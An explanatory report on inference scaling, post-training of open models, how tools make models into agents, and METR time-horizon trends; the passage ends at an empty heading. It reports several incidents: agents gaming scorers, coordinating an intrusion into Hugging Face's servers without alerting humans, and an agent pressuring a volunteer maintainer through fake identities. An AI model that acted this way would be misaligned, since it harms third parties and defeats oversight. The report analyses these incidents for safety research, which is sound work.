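Inference scaling means using more compute while a model works on a task. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, make several attempts, or take more steps with tools. Repeated attempts are especially useful when someone can check the results. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Without a way to tell which attempt is right, the user has to rely on a weaker method, such as choosing the most common answer.

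The best-known measurements come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute.

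In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used these and later results to argue that future progress will be expensive. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute (two tenfold increases) would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute (four tenfold increases). Ord argues that developers could afford such increases only while they were using very little compute for reinforcement learning.

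He also argues that much of the benefit of this training comes from helping models use longer reasoning well. In one example from the online version of his essay, *How well does RL scale*, training improved the model somewhat at the same reasoning length, but reasoning about 30 times longer gave a much larger boost. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over many users, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

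Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but it doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the charts have few data points. Small differences in the scores change the result a lot because the calculation uses powers of ten. Using the approximate scores above as exact values gives about 4,000 instead of 10,000. Better training methods can also change how fast scores rise with compute. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, although they used far less compute than OpenAI.

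Epoch AI also objects that high costs don't last. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

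The two positions are partly compatible, because Ord is mainly concerned with what the best performance costs at a given time, and Epoch AI with what the same performance costs later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found evidence for both. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen quickly, but much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has come from more expensive models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that total costs also rise because models now complete larger tasks, which doesn't make them less efficient if the cost rises only in proportion to the length of the task.

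High inference costs therefore give only temporary protection when a model is released openly. In an example from Epoch AI, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years if costs fell tenfold a year. Many criminal groups could afford even $50,000 for a single valuable attack. Cost is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to run thousands of agents at once.

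### Improving a model after release

Researchers knew before the first reasoning models that changes made after pretraining could add a lot of capability. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published work on five kinds of improvement: tool use, better prompts, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. For each one, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a 20-fold increase. At the recent growth rate, training compute takes about one to two years to increase that much. Where the improvement required fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

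These gains apply to particular tasks, so a developer can't simply multiply them together. But many of the methods don't require a frontier company's resources, and Davidson and colleagues warned that a wide range of people could use them.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a small dataset and a simple intervention could improve a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on only 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop too early, their software added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work and correct mistakes. The resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

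The extra "Wait" raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems out of 30. It matters more that the model could learn to reason at length from only 1,000 examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability was already latent in the pretrained weights, which is plausible because so few examples can't teach much mathematics.

However, Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning in the original examples, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a later version, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead. The model was trained to imitate a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering the same methods through reinforcement learning. An open model can therefore improve when someone else releases a better model, even if its own developer does nothing.

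The s1 result led to an argument that regulators should judge an open model by its pretraining loss and training compute, which limit what others can later get out of it, instead of by what it can do on release day. The argument's example is Llama-3-405B, a much larger open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, before the 1,000 examples or any public reasoning model to copy existed. By February 2025, anyone with enough hardware could have fine-tuned Llama-3-405B on the examples and probably obtained a strong reasoning model. Meta's tests before release could not have measured this ability.

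The argument is reasonable, but s1 doesn't prove it, because Muennighoff and colleagues worked with Qwen models and other model families may respond differently. The practical effect was also small, because DeepSeek-R1 was already available with open weights and was cheaper to run. Shen and colleagues' chess findings give some support to using pretraining loss as a guide, but a low loss can't show which dangerous skill someone will be able to add.

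### GLM-5.3

A larger example came in August 2026, when the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The model has 753 billion parameters and uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation tests, and "every gain comes from post-training".

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai did this. The company gave the model a larger and more varied set of simulated workplaces, with tasks that resembled long engineering projects. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was training slowly, fix the problem, and show that the output was no worse. Z.ai needed more of these environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build many of them.

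Another agent checked that each task was possible and then graded the model's work. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and trusted it only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also tried to stop the model from earning rewards through loopholes without doing the task. These checks allow reinforcement learning on work that has no single correct answer, but a grader's mistake can teach the model the wrong thing.

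Z.ai called GLM-5.3's new cyber skills "emergent" and said that they developed faster than it expected. It had deliberately added data and tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but it had not intended such a large gain in building attacks that use those flaws. Wei and colleagues used "emergent" for abilities that appear only in larger models, but GLM-5.3 is the same size as its predecessor.

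Two months of work on an existing base model can therefore change its risk considerably. GLM-5.2's weights were available under a permissive licence, so a test of that model in June would have been an outdated guide to what others might build from it by August. Z.ai's success shows that the base model could support these skills, but outsiders without its training methods, environments and computing resources might not have added them as quickly. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety work.

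### What further training requires

The hardware needed depends on the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Full training needs several times more memory, although methods that adjust only a small part of a model need less. GLM-5.3 was downloaded about 410,000 times in a month from Hugging Face, where its page listed 37 compressed versions but only 3 fine-tuned ones. Many people can compress or run a model for every one who trains it further, though the page wouldn't include private versions.

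Reinforcement learning at scale also requires skill. Khatri and colleagues' initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and they spent hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours finding and testing a better one. Their largest run alone would cost several hundred thousand dollars at a rental price of a few dollars per GPU-hour. But others can now use the published method without repeating the search.

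The training data may be the hardest part to replace. A program can check whether software crashes, so an attacker could build automatic graders for some cyber tasks. Checking advice about laboratory biology may take an expert or a real experiment, which makes each example slower and more expensive to produce. Further training is therefore likely to add cyber skills more easily than biology skills, unless a stronger model can supply good examples to imitate.

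Developers can allow for some of this before release. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that others could do with them. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) proposes a cheaper test for models that have not yet learned to use tools reliably. Researchers use successful attempts by fully trained agents to judge such a model's potential, rather than asking it to complete a whole programming task. Across ten pairs of models, the method ranked the base models in nearly the same order as their trained versions ranked on a programming benchmark. It needs examples of success, so it can't test for an ability that no model has yet shown.

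## How tools turn a model into an agent, and what that adds to the risk

A language model on its own can write a fix for a broken program, but it can't test the fix. An agent can run the program, read the error message and try again. It can do this because of the scaffold, software that lists the available tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, in the model's input. The model requests a tool by writing its name and settings in a fixed format, and the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the input. The model still only produces text, so what an agent can do to the outside world depends on which requests the scaffold carries out and with whose permissions.

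### A program repair from start to finish

Suppose a library asks an agent to fix the program that calculates its overdue fines. One of the program's 12 automated tests fails because the program charges 20 pence for a book returned on its due date. The agent's goal is to make all 12 tests pass without changing them.

| Turn | Reasoning and tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan to find the failing test first and then the code behind it. Run the tests. | 11 pass, and the fine for a book returned on its due date is 20 pence instead of zero |
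| 2 | Search for the code that calculates fines and open it. | The code relies on a shared function that counts a book as due from the due date onwards |
| 3 | Change the shared function so that it leaves out the due date. Run the tests. | The fines test passes, but a test of the reminder emails now fails |
| 4 | Revise the plan, because reminders should still go out on the due date. Undo the change and save a note that the reminders depend on this function. | The code is back in its original state |
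| 5 | Change only the calculation of fines. Run the tests. | All 12 pass |
| 6 | Stop and describe the change. | A librarian can review it |

After each turn, the scaffold adds the reasoning, the tool call and the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before its next turn. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, gives the usual notation. At turn t, the model chooses an action a_t with probability π(a_t | c_t), where c_t is the context so far. Reasoning changes only the context, but a tool call can also change something outside it, such as the library's code.

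The model's weights don't change during the task, so the agent's memory of it consists of the context and any notes it has saved. The context has limited room, so on a long task the scaffold has to shorten it, for example by replacing old turns with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that this can remove safety rules. A summary meant to keep what is useful for the task may omit a rule that never comes up until the agent breaks it. If the instruction to leave the tests alone were lost from the library agent's context, deleting the failing test would look like a quick way to finish.

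### How models learned to use tools

The pattern of thought, action and result comes from *ReAct* (2022), which prompted a model with a few worked examples that alternated written thoughts with actions. This worked better than earlier methods that used reasoning or actions alone, but the reason is less certain. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the gains to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems, and found that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could affect performance. An agent still benefits from seeing real results, whichever explanation is right.

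Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, taught a model to use tools through training rather than prompting. The researchers had a model insert possible tool calls, such as a request to a calculator, into ordinary text. They kept the calls whose results helped the model predict the words that followed, then trained the model on the text with those calls included.

Developers now also train tool use with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions and limit their effects on anything outside. In some of this training, models can delegate work to other agents. As with any automatic grading, training also reinforces shortcuts that the grader misses. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package found a security flaw in the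 testing system, used it to copy the original package and received a high reward. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also assess how an agent did the work and reward it for stopping when a task is broken.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ, which falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

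| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically zero | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Once a model is fairly reliable, a tiny improvement per step greatly lengthens the tasks it can complete, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. This follows from the same arithmetic that people often cite as a reason to doubt agents. Going from 512 steps to 1,024 only requires raising the success rate per step from 99.86% to 99.93%, a change that would barely show up on a benchmark of single steps.

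An agent that checks its work and retries failed steps is more likely to finish a long task than the table suggests. If a check catches a share c of the errors and the agent retries once after each caught error, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)cp. With p = 99% and a check that catches 90% of errors, the rate rises to 99.89%, and the chance of completing 100 steps goes from 37% to about 90%. The library agent's tests were a check of this kind. The calculation assumes that the check never rejects good work, that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the agent can undo the failed step, as it can with a file edit but not with a sent email.

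An agent's errors aren't independent of each other. An early mistake changes the situation the agent faces in later decisions, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how agents reuse their own flawed intermediate results and so produce more errors. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption, not an established law. In practice, long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

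Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, about 37% of its 100-step runs contain no error. If the errors all fall in one run out of ten, 90% of the runs contain no error, but the remaining runs average ten errors each. An agent with clustered errors looks much better on a test of completed tasks, but its rare failures are much worse, and an evaluator who runs only a few tests could miss them.

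### The same model in a different scaffold

Tools, memory, checks and retries all depend on the scaffold, so the same weights can produce a weak agent or a strong one. Davidson and colleagues compared improvements such as better scaffolds with extra training compute.

A scaffold can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure during hacking tasks. When the company ran a model with ChatGPT's production scaffold and standing instructions, instead of the bare evaluation setup, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold. The test measured the model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Safety measures outside the weights are limited because someone who downloads a model can run it in any scaffold.

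### What autonomy adds

A person who asks a chatbot for advice can read the answer before acting on it. An agent acts on its own output, and this adds to the risk in several ways:

- Nobody has to approve each step, so a mistake can lead to many more actions before a person sees it.
- Agents can act faster than people can review their work. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and went ahead when none replied.
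- An operator who has one working agent can run thousands of copies, limited mainly by the cost of compute.
- Mistakes and unwanted aims can reach real files, accounts and servers, including those of people who never agreed to take part.

Defenders benefit from the same speed. After the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American policy institute CSIS.

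### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart from one another.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never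 intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. One agent, stuck on such a task, left a message in a shared service for installing software, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined it.

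The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, in which the scorer also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive that check. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues judged that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did, even with much more time. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags at the start, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

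The attack grew out of this work. On 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined it within hours. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

To judge motive, Wijk and colleagues examined the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they worked. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour. Getting access to the scorer or information about it came up in 97 cases, and finding solutions or records of earlier attempts came up in 89. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the answers and calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver"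 of the incident. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since most agents gave both reasons and both were ways of cheating.

Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to take part. One agent involved in the hacking vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to data, because it considered this manipulating a real person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

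People had earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

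OpenAI defined the period that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators agreed with the company on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although it had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often accepted the agents' point of view. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI had power over its text and over future access. Despite these limits, the main events are well supported because OpenAI's own account agrees on them, but the figures for motives are less certain.

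### The UK tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident later in July. It was running seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access enabled and the developers' hacking filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

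Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These numbers are a poor basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security alert did not come until 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

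The test itself was part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told them to stay off other people's systems, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. AISI is also unsure to what extent the agent's reasoning treated its targets as real people rather than as part of a simulation.

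The agents never broke out of AISI's sandbox, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the Hugging Face intrusion about whether agents can escape containment. It is stronger evidence about deception, because the target was a person, whereas the OpenAI agents mostly tried to deceive an automatic scorer.

### What the incidents show

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suits an agent that pursues a requested goal by means nobody wanted, whether or not the agent has a will of its own.

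An essay in Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of the Breakthrough Institute, uses this point to criticize the wider alarm. The two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They think the agents had learned these tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, and turned off its usual safeguards. The writers accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. But they argue that every high-profile incident happened in a setting meant to test a model's limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They would rather see more attention go to people who misuse AI.

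One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, took a very different view, calling the intrusion "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. OpenAI also used the term "warning shot".

The two sides disagree more about how far the behaviour generalises than about what happened. OpenAI's explanation supports much of the Breakthrough essay. The company found that this type of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, that training reinforced it, and that the production scaffold greatly reduced it. AISI also reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

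These incidents also happen outside tests of a model's limits, however. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another in May, during training, and they gained internet access without permission later that month. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A tactic learned in training can still do harm elsewhere, and the agents carried theirs over to a company that had nothing to do with their task.

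For the argument about open release, whether a model has volition matters less than where its safeguards are. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example when it obediently helps a criminal. Someone who wanted to attack Hugging Face would need only a capable agent that follows instructions. The Breakthrough essay describes the safeguards around commercial models as reassuring, but many of them are part of the developer's service. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights and cut off its own researchers' access, steps that work only while nobody else has a copy.

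## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete alone

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years. Once models get nearly everything right, researchers move to a harder test, and the new scores don't continue the old curve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how the nonprofit METR avoids this problem by measuring every task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

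Time horizons have risen so regularly that forecasters often extrapolate from them to predict when AI will be able to do a week's or a month's work. Their predictions depend heavily on which years they extrapolate from.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Their 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest took many hours. The method has five steps:

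1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. An agent attempts each task several times (METR now uses six runs), and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
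4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

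A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The people METR hires have about five years' experience on average but start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

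In the first results, GPT-2 (2019) failed every task that took people more than a minute, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of 59 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

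### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table gives some of those results and two later ones, for Claude Opus 4.6 (from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026) and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
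|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
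| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake was in regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too steep, and it made the curves too flat. If a model passes most of the tasks, a curve that is too flat reaches 50% success at too long a task length. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction. A 20% cut would lower that model's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, well inside its interval.

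### A year's growth from Claude Opus 4.5

If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for trends that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024. The table applies each of them to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, using a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours, as in similar projections in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

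| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Reaches one month | Reaches one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 | December 2027 |

After one year, the fastest trend gives a horizon almost five times as long as the slowest. The starting point is uncertain too. With a doubling time of 131 days, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone would allow a horizon of 20 to 84 hours in November 2026.

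New measurements haven't settled which trend is right. The three trends predicted horizons of about 7, 8 and 9 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is above all three predictions, but the interval around it, 5 to 66 hours, included them all.

The case for the fast trend is that growth sped up in 2024. GPT-4's horizon barely moved during 2023, but horizons climbed quickly once developers began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. A trend line that starts in 2019 averages this period with slower years. However, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of developers' computing costs.

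AI systems that help with AI research could instead speed up progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

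The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets shared most of their tasks and the trends covered mostly the same models. The estimated task lengths for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

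METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while the assumption held fairly well above 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

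Models crossed this easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025, and growth in those years accounts for the speed of the fast trend. On the new task set, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days. These doubling times are imprecise because they compare single models with wide intervals, but they suggest that 89 days is somewhat too short for horizons above an hour and 196 days is too long.

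### Half the time, or four times out of five

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed much more than half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are far shorter.

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, much as a radioactive substance decays:

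p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If errors are independent and equally likely in each minute of human work, the chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon in minutes. The 80% horizon would then be 0.32h, or about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of it.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gave METR's early figures for o3 and GPT-5. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. All of these come from the original task set.

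| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The model is somewhat off for o3 and badly off for Claude Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon tripled between those two releases, while the 80% horizon rose by only about a third. METR says the two trends are very similar over the long run, but they implied very different amounts of progress in 2025.

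One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, then over six runs it would succeed every time on only 1 task in 64, fail every time on another 1 in 64, and have mixed results on the rest.

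Retrying helps less than it would if errors were independent, because the agent tends to fail the same tasks again. It still helps with tasks the agent completes on some attempts but not others. An agent that succeeds half the time or less can also be useful to someone who can check the results and doesn't mind failures, such as an attacker looking for one weak target among many. The 50% horizon may understate the length of tasks that person can use the agent for, but it greatly overstates the length for someone who needs dependable work without supervision.

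Nobody knows the horizons at very high reliability. Ord's model implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, while a logistic curve through its two measured values implies about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR needs tasks that an agent can't do in order to find where the agent starts to fail, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Its 228 tasks included 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Only 5 tasks take 16 hours or more, so one more success among them raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

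METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated" weeks after METR introduced it. Timothy B. Lee reported that METR's David Rein called the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and leaves models with 50% horizons above 16 hours out of its trend fit. This excludes unreliable values but also removes the strongest models, so the fit could miss a recent acceleration. The paper's error bands come from resampling the models and, as the paper states, don't cover uncertainty about the tasks.

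Cheating also makes the horizons harder to measure. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which an agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. It then decides whether to count such a run as a failure, leave it out or let the score stand. Counting every such run as a failure can understate an agent's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while letting the scores stand gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR obtained three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating.

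METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title. METR's update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

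### Tidy tasks and real work

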